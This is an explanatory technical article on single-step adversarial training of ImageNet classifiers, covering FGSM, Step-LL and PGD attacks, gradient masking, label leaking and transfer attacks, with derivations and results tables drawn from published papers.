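# Gradient masking from single-step adversarial training on ImageNet

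## What are fast-gradient-sign examples, and why train a classifier on them?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most methods for making one follow the model's gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with each pixel of the image. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, generates new adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. In 2016, researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI applied it to ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, using examples made with a single gradient step each. The resulting models resisted single-step attacks almost completely. Much of that resistance came from gradient masking, in which a model's gradient no longer leads to changes that would fool the model, even though such changes still exist.

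### The attacker's budget and access

An altered image is of interest only if it still looks like the original, so researchers fix in advance how much the attacker may change it. The usual limit, set in the maximum norm, allows every pixel value to change by up to ε, the perturbation budget. In symbols, ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. For ImageNet, ε is measured on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to ε ≤ 16, about 6% of the range, because people see changes of that size as slight noise if they notice them at all. A real attacker need not respect this limit. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, say that robustness in this norm is not the end goal of security, and use it as a standard setting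 in which to expose weak defences.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients exactly, while a black-box attacker has no such access. Keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection, because an image altered to fool one model often fools another. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model (the source) and uses it on another (the target). Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used this attack on a handwritten-digit classifier that the online service MetaMind had trained for them without revealing its workings. They had the service label 150 digit images and variants of them, trained a substitute network on those labels, and computed adversarial images on the substitute. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of these images.

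### One gradient step

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Write J(x, y) for the loss, the quantity that training drives down; it is high when the model gives the true class y a low probability. The attacker wants a perturbation η that makes J(x + η, y) as large as possible within the budget. For a deep network nobody can solve that exactly, so FGSM replaces the loss with its linear approximation at x:

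J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g · η, where g = ∇ₓJ(x, y)

The term g · η is a sum over pixels of gᵢηᵢ, and the attacker can set each ηᵢ independently between −ε and ε. The best setting is +ε wherever gᵢ is positive and −ε wherever it is negative, which gives

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Under this approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. The perturbation depends only on the signs of the gradients, so a pixel with a tiny gradient changes as much as one with a large gradient. Computing the perturbation takes one backward pass through the network.

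Changes too small to notice can shift a model's output a lot because they add up across an image's many pixels. MNIST is a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values that run from 0 to 1 here. If all 784 weights of a linear MNIST model have the same size m, for example, FGSM with ε = 0.25 shifts the model's output by 0.25 × 784 × m = 196m. Random noise of ±0.25 per pixel mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the output by about 0.25 × √784 × m = 7m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

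For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the budget. It raised the error from 1.6% to 99% when the classifier had to tell 3s from 7s. For a deep network, FGSM only estimates the worst perturbation, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how close the loss is to linear between x and the edge of the budget.

On ImageNet, FGSM has a drawback that does not arise with ten digits. Many of the 1,000 classes are close neighbours, and an attack that merely raises the loss may turn one breed of sled dog into another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio therefore aimed at the class ℓ that the model considers least likely for the image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the single-step form, known as Step-LL:

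x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, ℓ))

The sign flips because the attacker now wants to lower the loss that measures how far the model is from predicting ℓ. Step-LL chooses ℓ from the model's output and never uses the true label.

### Many small steps

An iterative attack recomputes the gradient as it goes. It starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) )

where Clip pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and also keeps it within the range of valid pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one level per step and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which comes to 20 steps at ε = 16. The least-likely-class version, Iter-LL, subtracts α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, ℓ)) instead. Because each gradient only has to be right over a short distance, an iterative attack can follow a curved loss where FGSM would overshoot. The difference on an undefended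 ImageNet classifier is large. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues report top-1 error rates (how often the model's first answer is wrong) of 63% to 69% under FGSM for budgets from 2 to 32, and say that Iter-LL can exceed 99%.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, is the version that later work treats as the yardstick. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

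xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) )

where Π projects back onto the set of allowed images. With a maximum-norm budget that projection is the same clipping as before, so what sets PGD apart in practice is its starting point, which the attacker draws at random from within the budget. (Tramèr and colleagues had already put a random step in front of a single gradient step, in an attack they called R+FGSM.) To see whether the starting point mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and it cannot rule out rare perturbations that do far more damage.

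### Training as a game between two optimisers

Adversarial training has a compact statement as a min-max problem. With θ for the model's weights, now written explicitly, the aim is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation finds the perturbation δ that increases the loss most for each image, and the outer minimisation chooses weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. Mądry and colleagues made this the standard formulation, though they trace such problems back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

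If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no perturbation within the budget can cause a misclassification, whichever attack is used. This guarantee is the appeal of a solution, but it requires the true maximum, and training has only the output of some attack. In each round, the trainer computes perturbations against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their original labels.

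Danskin's theorem justifies holding the perturbation fixed during the update if the perturbation is a true inner maximum, because a step that lowers the loss there also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's smoothness conditions, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments to support the method. The theorem does not justify the update when the attack stops far short of the maximum. FGSM and Step-LL make a single guess at the inner maximum, so a low training loss is evidence of robustness only as long as that guess stays close to the maximum.

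Researchers accepted that risk on ImageNet because multi-step attacks require so much computation. Each step of an attack needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, about as much work as a weight update. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training with a K-step attack takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. Their CIFAR-10 timings support this estimate. Ordinary training took 780 minutes, and training with a seven-step attack took 5,418 minutes, almost seven times as long.

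Adversarial training takes much more computation on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images (*THAT*, 2021) and requires much larger networks. Even with one attack step per example, Kurakin and colleagues spread their ImageNet training over 50 machines. Twenty steps would have increased the gradient computation several times over. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports that training on iterative examples took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. Full PGD training on ImageNet first came with *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which used 53 workers.

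### What the first experiment found on MNIST

Cheapness was the point of FGSM from the start. Earlier attempts to train on adversarial examples had relied on a slow optimiser to make each one, which ruled out experiments of any size. With FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new examples at every update, and they trained on an equal mixture of the two losses:

0.5 · J(θ, x, y) + 0.5 · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

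Their test case was a maxout network (one whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) on MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. This is about 64 levels out of 255, which would be a very large change to a photograph. People can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper.

In 2014, there were two reasons to train a classifier on FGSM examples: it became harder to fool and slightly more accurate on unaltered digits. Adversarial training reduced the network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped (the error rate was 86.2% for noise of ±ε and 90.4% for noise spread evenly between −ε and ε), so the benefit came from the direction of the perturbation rather than its size. On unaltered digits, the original network's error rate fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network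 averaged 0.782% over five runs.

In the same experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues also computed FGSM examples on the original network and transferred them to the adversarially trained one. The trained network got 19.6% of these wrong, compared with 17.9% of the examples computed from its own gradient. Its own gradient should produce the more harmful examples, because a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can and also knows the exact slope of the loss at the image under attack. If a perturbation computed on another network does more harm, the trained network's own gradient is not pointing in the most harmful direction available.

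The gap is 1.7 percentage points, or about 170 of the 10,000 test images. That is too large to attribute to the choice of test images, but it is one comparison on one small dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues took the transfer figures as a sign of robustness, because examples made on the adversarially trained network caused a 40.9% error rate on the original. Tramèr and colleagues later listed the result among earlier work that had "hinted" at a weakness to black-box attacks.

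### Gradient masking gets its name

Much wider gaps appeared two years later. The first version of Papernot and colleagues' black-box paper, from February 2016, did not cover defences. A revision in November added tests of adversarial training. They trained networks on FGSM examples at one perturbation size, then attacked them at the same size or a larger one. The white-box attack used FGSM on the network's own gradient, and the transferred examples came from a substitute model.

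| Budget in training | Budget in attack | White-box success | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

An attacker without the weights fooled the network trained on perturbations of size 0.15 far more often than one who had the weights and used FGSM. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against small perturbations only hides the gradient, while training against larger ones stops the black-box attack. The table supports the first claim well, but the second rests on two rows, and in one of them the transferred examples still fooled the network slightly more often than FGSM examples made with its own weights.

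The November revision also appears to be the first text to contain the term "gradient masking". Papernot and colleagues used it for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example was replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by finding the most similar training example and so has no gradient to follow. Days later, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), a survey with Papernot as first author, credited the term to the black-box paper and explained why masking fails. It describes a model whose output is so flat around each training image that the gradient is close to zero and the attacker cannot tell which way to change the image. A substitute model lacks these flat regions, so the attacker can follow its gradient instead. The resulting perturbation transfers because the defended model still makes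 the underlying mistakes.

Gradients can be useless for reasons other than flatness. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), a critique of a method for scoring robustness, counts gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction as masked, and adds that a defender may cause any of these problems unintentionally. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) covers all these cases by defining gradient masking as a failure of the local gradient to usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. It describes masking as still among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and is later broken.

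*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes gradient masking that is built into a defence from masking that a model learns. It reserves the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose construction makes masking inevitable, for instance because they pass the image through an operation that has no derivative. Other models learn during training to make their gradients point the wrong way, and the paper's example of this is the work of Tramèr and colleagues on single-step adversarial training.

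## What did the first ImageNet-scale experiment do and find?

Until late 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues applied it to ImageNet with Inception v3, an image classifier Google had built for that dataset. The trained network was almost as accurate on images altered by the single-step Step-LL attack as on unaltered ones. Iterative attacks still defeated it, but Kurakin and colleagues argued that those attacks would be hard to use without access to the network's weights.

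### The training recipe

Fifty machines trained the network in step with one another. Each handled a minibatch of 32 images, so every weight update drew on 1,600 images. Training ran for about 150,000 updates, which Tramèr and colleagues give as 187 passes through the dataset. For each update, every machine did the following:

1. It read 32 labelled images.
2. For 16 of them, it drew a budget ε at random, computed a Step-LL perturbation from the network's current weights, and replaced the image with the altered version.
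3. It computed the loss on the mixed batch and used the gradient of that loss to update the weights.

The loss gives the adversarial images less weight than the clean ones:

Loss = [ Σ J(x, y) over clean images + λ · Σ J(x′, y) over adversarial images ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

Here m = 32 is the minibatch size, k = 16 is the number of adversarial images in it, and λ = 0.3 is their weight relative to clean images. The denominator is 16 + 4.8 = 20.8, so the adversarial images supply 4.8/20.8, or about 23%, of the total weight. In the 2014 MNIST experiment, they supplied half.

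Kurakin and colleagues found that mixing clean and adversarial images in each batch was important for making adversarial training work with batch normalisation, which the 2014 experiment had not used. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and variance over the current batch. Once training ends, the network uses a single set of stored averages instead. The researchers did not explain why mixing mattered, but a likely reason is that with separate clean and adversarial batches, the network would learn under two different sets of statistics, and the stored averages would match neither.

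Most of the gain in accuracy under attack came from making only four of the 32 images in each minibatch adversarial. This raised accuracy under Step-LL at ε = 16 from 29.7% to 65.8% without reducing clean accuracy. With 16 adversarial images, accuracy under attack reached 75.4%, but clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Replacing all 32, as earlier work on small datasets had done, added only 0.4 points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3.

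Kurakin and colleagues varied ε during training because a network trained with a fixed ε became robust only to perturbations of that size. This makes sense for a single-step attack, which moves every pixel by the full ε, so training at one setting leaves out the smaller perturbations that the budget also allows. They drew ε separately for each image from a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 8 levels, ignoring the sign and cutting off at 16. Half of the draws are below about 5 levels, so large perturbations were fairly rare in training.

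They chose Step-LL after comparing several ways to make the training images. After 90,000 updates, a network without adversarial training had 36.7% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16. Training on Step-LL raised this to 72.2%, and targeting a random class instead of the least likely one worked equally well (72.5%). Training on random noise of ±ε lowered it to 32.7%. FGSM training scored highest, at 83.2%, but only because its perturbations revealed the true label, an effect the paper calls label leaking. A version of FGSM that used the network's predicted class instead of the true label reached 40.0%, only 3.3 percentage points above the network without adversarial training, although the paper's main text says that training on any single-step attack increases robustness to all the others.

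Two details of the recipe had less effect. Training used only clean images for the first 10,000 updates, mainly so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained model. Introducing adversarial images later than that reduced accuracy against large perturbations by up to 4%. The usual Inception v3 regularisers also stayed on by default, including label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class, and dropout, which randomly silences units during training. Turning off either or both improved adversarial accuracy by 1% to 1.5% and reduced clean accuracy by up to 0.5%.

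### Resistance to one step, but not to several

The table gives top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. "Basic iterative" is the iterative attack that uses the true label. Rows with the same kind of training differ slightly in clean accuracy because their figures come from different points in training.

| Attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
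| Step-LL | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Step-LL | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iter-LL | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iter-LL | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy against Step-LL at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 points. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the network's first five guesses, rose from 57.2% to 91.4%, compared with 93.8% on clean images.

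Adversarial training slightly reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet images, although it had slightly improved accuracy on clean MNIST digits. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that it acts as a regulariser. On a small dataset, where a network tends to memorise its training examples, a regulariser improves accuracy on new ones. ImageNet models still make many errors on their own training images, so constraining them further can reduce accuracy. They recommended adversarial training when a model overfits or when security matters, and considered it the best security defence then known.

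In the Step-LL rows, accuracy barely depends on ε and sometimes rises as ε grows. A larger ε permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so an optimal attack would never become weaker as ε grew. Step-LL can become weaker because it always uses the full ε. The ordinary network shows the same pattern (27.2% at ε = 8 and 29.5% at ε = 16), so the pattern alone is weak evidence of what adversarial training did to the network.

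The iterative attacks are much more informative, because nearly all of the adversarially trained network's apparent robustness disappeared once the attacker recomputed the gradient between steps. At ε = 2, the formula that Kurakin and colleagues used for the number of steps gives 2.5, so Iter-LL took two or three steps of one level each. This reduced the network's accuracy to 29.1%, while a single step of the same total size left it at 73.5%. At ε = 16, Iter-LL reduced accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network.

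Under the basic iterative attack, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every value of ε. This difference probably means little, because accuracy can vary by about two points between training runs. In a separate experiment, another network trained on Step-LL images scored 21.0% at ε = 16, while the one in the table scored 23.2%.

Training on iterative examples did not make the network robust either, and it significantly reduced clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues gave no figures for these results, but thought much larger models might be necessary. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* later showed that PGD training could be run on the same architecture, again with 1,600 images per update.

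Changing the network's activation function, the simple non-linear operation each unit applies to its input, helped only against small perturbations. The standard function passes positive signals through unchanged. An alternative that damps large signals raised accuracy under Iter-LL from 8.0% to 25.8% at ε = 4, but accuracy was only 2.4% at ε = 16. The alternative also lowered accuracy by about two points on clean images and ten points under Step-LL.

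### Why the basic iterative attack stalled

At ε = 16, Iter-LL fooled both networks on nearly every image, but the basic iterative attack left roughly a quarter of the images correctly classified. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* does not explain this difference. Adversarial training cannot be the cause, because the ordinary network classified as many images correctly under the basic attack as the adversarially trained one did.

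The same stall had appeared a few months earlier in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, where Kurakin and colleagues attacked an undefended Inception v3 at ε = 16 on 102 randomly chosen images. The basic iterative attack left 28.4% of them correctly classified, and Iter-LL left 1.0%. Iter-LL fooled the model on nearly all the images that survived the basic attack, so the basic attack had failed to find perturbations that existed. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) confirmed that raising the loss on the true label can work on this architecture. Their ten-step version of the attack fooled an undefended Inception v3 on 100.0% of the images they tested.

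Label smoothing offers a plausible explanation. Kurakin and colleagues define J as the cost function used to train the model, and Inception v3's training cost included smoothing by default. With K classes and a smoothing factor α, smoothing asks the network to give each wrong class a probability of α/K instead of zero. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, worked out how this changes the loss. Let M_u be the margin by which the network's raw score for the true class exceeds its score for a wrong class u, and let p_u be the probability it gives to u. Their result is equivalent to

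∂J/∂M_u = α/K − p_u

Without smoothing, α is zero and the right-hand side is always negative, so an attacker who raises the loss always shrinks the margin. With smoothing, the right-hand side becomes positive when p_u falls below α/K. For α = 0.1 and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that threshold is 0.0001. If every wrong class is below it, the network gives the correct class a probability above 90%, and an attack that increases the smoothed loss raises that probability further, moving the image away from misclassification.

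This would explain two features of the results. Images that the network classified confidently at the start would keep their correct label however many steps the attack took, while the network would badly misclassify most of the others. The accuracies fit this split. At ε = 16 the trained network had 23.2% top-1 and 26.8% top-5 accuracy, so when the correct label was not ranked first, it was usually outside the top five too. Under Step-LL the ordinary network had 29.5% and 57.2%. Smoothing would also not weaken Iter-LL, because that attack lowers the loss on a wrong class, and the smoothed loss is lowest when the network is about 90% sure of that class.

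The explanation remains an inference, since Fu and colleagues were studying other networks. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* also provides evidence against it, because the paper defines its loss without smoothing and the attack stalled there too. Either the code differed from the definition or something else contributed to the stall.

Smoothing the labels in training, but not in the attacker's loss, can also stall an iterative attack, though it seems to need more smoothing. On CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues trained a network with smoothed labels and no adversarial images, and it kept 75.10% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0% for the same architecture without smoothing. The effect was large only with smoothing factors above 0.3. An attack that chose its starting points more carefully cut the accuracy to 0.15%, so almost none of the robustness was real. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*,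 Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) found similar false robustness when they combined heavy smoothing with single-step adversarial training and a large random first step. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from zero to around 75% as they increased the smoothing, and the effect was much smaller when they trained on a ten-step attack.

The ImageNet models' 23% accuracy under the basic iterative attack therefore does not measure their robustness. Their 1.5% accuracy under Iter-LL is a better estimate, though still only an upper limit on their accuracy under a stronger attack.

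### Larger networks

Kurakin and colleagues first made Inception v3 deeper by adding two more of its building blocks. After adversarial training, the deeper network scored 78.1% on clean images and 74.4% under Step-LL at ε = 16, both half a point higher than the standard network. At ε = 2, it scored 75.4%, compared with 73.5% for the standard network.

Changing a network's depth changes several things about it at once, so they also varied its width alone. They multiplied the number of filters in every layer by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and at each size trained one network with adversarial examples and one without. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights between two layers. They measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, because wider networks were also more accurate on clean images.

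Ordinary networks were most robust at an intermediate width. Adversarially trained networks became more robust as width increased, and at double width the ratio approached 1 against single-step attacks. Against iterative attacks the ratio also tended to rise with width, with some exceptions, but it did not come close to 1 for any network. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that greater capacity improves robustness and recommended trying larger models. The evidence for this is much better for single-step attacks than for robustness in general, since a ratio near 1 means only that one long step along the network's own gradient barely lowers its accuracy.

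### The case for black-box safety

Even if iterative attacks fool the trained network, it might still withstand an attacker who has to transfer perturbations from another model. To measure how well the different attacks transfer, Kurakin and colleagues compared two copies of Inception v3 that started from different random weights, a third Inception v3 with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. For each pair of source and target networks, they used the source to perturb 1,000 test images and the target to classify them.

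Their main measure, the transfer rate, is the share of images that the target gets wrong among those that the source classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. The table gives results for attacks transferred from one Inception v3 copy to the other at ε = 16. The error rates cover all 1,000 images, including those the networks would have misclassified without any attack.

| Attack | Error rate on source | Transfer rate, top-1 | Transfer rate, top-5 | Error rate on target |
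|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 46% | 15% | 51% |
| Iter-LL | 100% | 13% | 8% | 32% |

The attack that fooled its source model most often transferred worst to other models. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source model's particular weights, though they did not test this. Dong and colleagues found the same trade-off when transferring attacks from Inception v3 to Inception v4. FGSM fooled the source on 72.3% of images and the target on 28.2%, while the iterative version fooled them on 100.0% and 22.8%. They also attributed the poor transfer to overfitting.

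From these results, Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the poor transfer of iterative examples gives "indirect robustness against black box adversarial attacks". Single-step attacks transfer well but the trained network resists them, and iterative attacks beat it but transfer badly, so an attacker without the weights seems to have nothing that works. The argument depends on four premises:

- An attacker without the weights can only transfer perturbations from another model.
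- Iterative attacks transfer poorly, including any that someone might invent later.
- Transfer rates between ordinary networks are a fair guide to transfer from an ordinary network to an adversarially trained one.
- A network that resists single-step perturbations computed from its own gradient also resists those computed on other models.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker without a model's weights can estimate its gradient by querying it and reading its confidence scores, instead of relying on transfer. The argument can still hold if it is limited to attackers who never query the target.

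The evidence that iterative attacks transfer poorly is strong for Iter-LL but weak for the basic iterative attack. The basic iterative attack's 46% in the table is a share of the images that fooled the source, and it fools the source on more images than FGSM does. If an attacker perturbed every image, the target's error rate would be 51% with the basic iterative attack and 52% with FGSM, although FGSM causes clearly more top-5 error (28% against 17%). Transfer rates rose with the perturbation budget ε. When ε went from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%.

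Kurakin and colleagues had no direct evidence about transfer to an adversarially trained network, because all four networks in their transfer tests had undergone ordinary training. They measured resistance to single-step attacks with perturbations computed on the trained network itself. Such a white-box attack is certain to be a harder test than a transferred one only if it makes the best use of the network's weights, and Step-LL may not. There was already some reason for doubt, since transferred examples had done slightly more harm than white-box ones on MNIST in 2014. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues, including Kurakin and Goodfellow, tried transferred attacks on the adversarially trained network and found that the conclusion about its resistance did not hold.

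## Why did the model do better on attacked images than on clean ones?

When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on FGSM examples and tested it with FGSM, it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of images attacked at ε = 8. They attributed this to label leaking, in which the network learns to infer the true label from the perturbation, because FGSM uses that label to compute it. A network trained and tested with Step-LL, which does not use the true label, was no more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Both networks trained for 150,000 updates with the same initial learning rate.

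| Attack in training and test | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step-LL | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The gain of 12.1 points means that at least 6,000 of the 50,000 validation images went from wrong to right when FGSM altered them.

### How a perturbation can carry a label

Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked on an image if and only if the network correctly classifies the adversarial version made with the true label but misclassifies the version made without it. This definition does not involve accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy falls below accuracy on attacked images only when enough labels leak to outweigh the images that the attack causes the network to misclassify.

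Their explanation is that a single step using the true label is a simple, predictable transformation, which a network can learn to recognise. The formula for the gradient shows where the label comes in. With the usual cross-entropy loss,

∇ₓJ(x, y) = Σⱼ pⱼ∇ₓzⱼ − ∇ₓz_y

where zⱼ is the network's raw score for class j and pⱼ is the probability it gives to that class. The sum is the same whatever the label. The last term depends on y, so a different label produces a different pattern of plus and minus signs for FGSM to add to the image.

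A toy network with two classes, +1 and −1, shows how easily an FGSM perturbation can reveal the class. The network computes the score w · x and chooses class +1 when the score is positive. FGSM subtracts ε · y · sign(w) from the image, where y is the true class, so there is one perturbation for each class. Let u be the average pixel value after reversing the sign of every pixel whose weight is negative. If the signs of the weights are balanced and irregular, the pixels of a large photograph nearly cancel out and u is close to zero. FGSM shifts u by −εy, which reveals the class.

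We can add two units to this network, one that raises the score when u is below −ε/2 and one that lowers it when u is above ε/2. Both are inactive on a clean image, so they do not affect the gradient that FGSM uses. On an FGSM image, one of them activates and pushes the score towards the true class.

Step-LL cannot leak labels in the same way, because a Step-LL image depends only on the original image and the network's weights. An FGSM image also depends on the true label, so it contains outside information that the network can use to correct its own mistakes.

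Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied and less predictable. In the toy network, the reason is more specific. Once a step is long enough to switch on one of the added units, the next gradient includes that unit's effect, and the attack reverses direction.

### Why nobody had noticed on MNIST

Kurakin and colleagues found that the adversarially trained MNIST classifier from 2014 also leaked labels. The effect peaked at ε = 0.3, where 79 of the 10,000 test images had leaked labels. Ordinary errors hid this gain of less than one percentage point, since the network still misclassified nearly a fifth of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. The network was also more than 99% accurate on clean digits, so its accuracy under attack could not have been even one point higher than its clean accuracy.

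The count of 79 may overstate how often the network inferred the label from the perturbation. An image also meets the definition if FGSM happened to be the weaker of the two attacks on it. A count for an ordinary network would show how often that happens, but Kurakin and colleagues do not give one.

### FGSM training on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues saw the same reversal on CIFAR-10. They trained a standard residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide, using ordinary images, FGSM examples or PGD examples. The table gives accuracy on the 10,000 test images at ε = 8.

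| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

FGSM training lowered clean accuracy by about five points and gave no protection against PGD. Testing only with FGSM would rank the wide FGSM-trained network far above the wide PGD-trained one, at 95.1% against 56.1%. Under PGD, the FGSM-trained network fell to zero while the PGD-trained one kept 45.8%. Adding a small random step before the FGSM gradient would not have exposed the problem either, since the FGSM-trained networks still scored 90.4% and 95.0%.

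Mądry and colleagues call this label leaking and attribute it to the network overfitting to the very restricted set of adversarial examples that FGSM produces. They add that FGSM is a reasonable training attack when ε is small, because the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples.

### Leaking after training without true labels

A network can show the effect even when it is trained on Step-LL examples, which are made without the true label. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a recipe close to that of Kurakin and colleagues, using Step-LL for the adversarial half of each batch. The network scored 92.3% on clean images, 90.7% under Step-LL and 95.2% under FGSM at ε = 16.

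Na and colleagues argue that label leaking is a natural result of adversarial training, and they try to explain it by the shape of the loss. FGSM works only while the gradient further along the step points in a similar direction to the gradient at the clean image. They measured the correlation between the two gradients on 128 test images, using 20-layer networks. The correlation fell faster along the attack direction than along a random one, and after Step-LL training it became slightly negative for ε between about 1 and 3. They argue that where the correlation is negative, a longer step lowers the loss instead of raising it.

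The total change in loss along the step is

J(x + εs, y) − J(x, y) = ∫₀^ε s · ∇ₓJ(x + ts, y) dt, where s = sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

At the start of the step the integrand is positive, because it equals the sum of the |gᵢ|. The loss ends below its starting value only if later negative values outweigh this early rise. A slightly negative average correlation over a short range explains why accuracy might stop falling, but not, by itself, why it would exceed the clean level. At ε = 2, the 110-layer network's accuracy under FGSM was 86.0%, still below its clean accuracy.

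The true label was absent from training, but FGSM used it in the test. Accuracy was 95.2% when the attack used the true label and 90.7% when it did not, so at least 4.5% of the test images had leaked labels by Kurakin and colleagues' definition.

Step-LL training could plausibly teach a network to read labels from FGSM images. When the network is confident and correct, p_y is close to 1, and the Step-LL direction is roughly the sign of ∇ₓz_ℓ − ∇ₓz_y, which shares the label-dependent term −∇ₓz_y with the FGSM direction. This term gives information only about the network's own prediction during training, but in an FGSM test it gives information about the true label, even for images that the network would otherwise get wrong. Na and colleagues' measurements are compatible with this explanation, since gradients at Step-LL and FGSM versions of the same image remained highly correlated.

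### Does the network read the label, or is the attack just weak?

The loss can be curved even when the perturbation contains information about the label, as in the toy network, where the loss rises over the first half of the step and falls once an added unit switches on. Computing the perturbation with a wrong label can separate the two explanations. The network should still give the answer that the image supports if the attack is merely weak, but should give the wrong label if it is using the label information in the perturbation.

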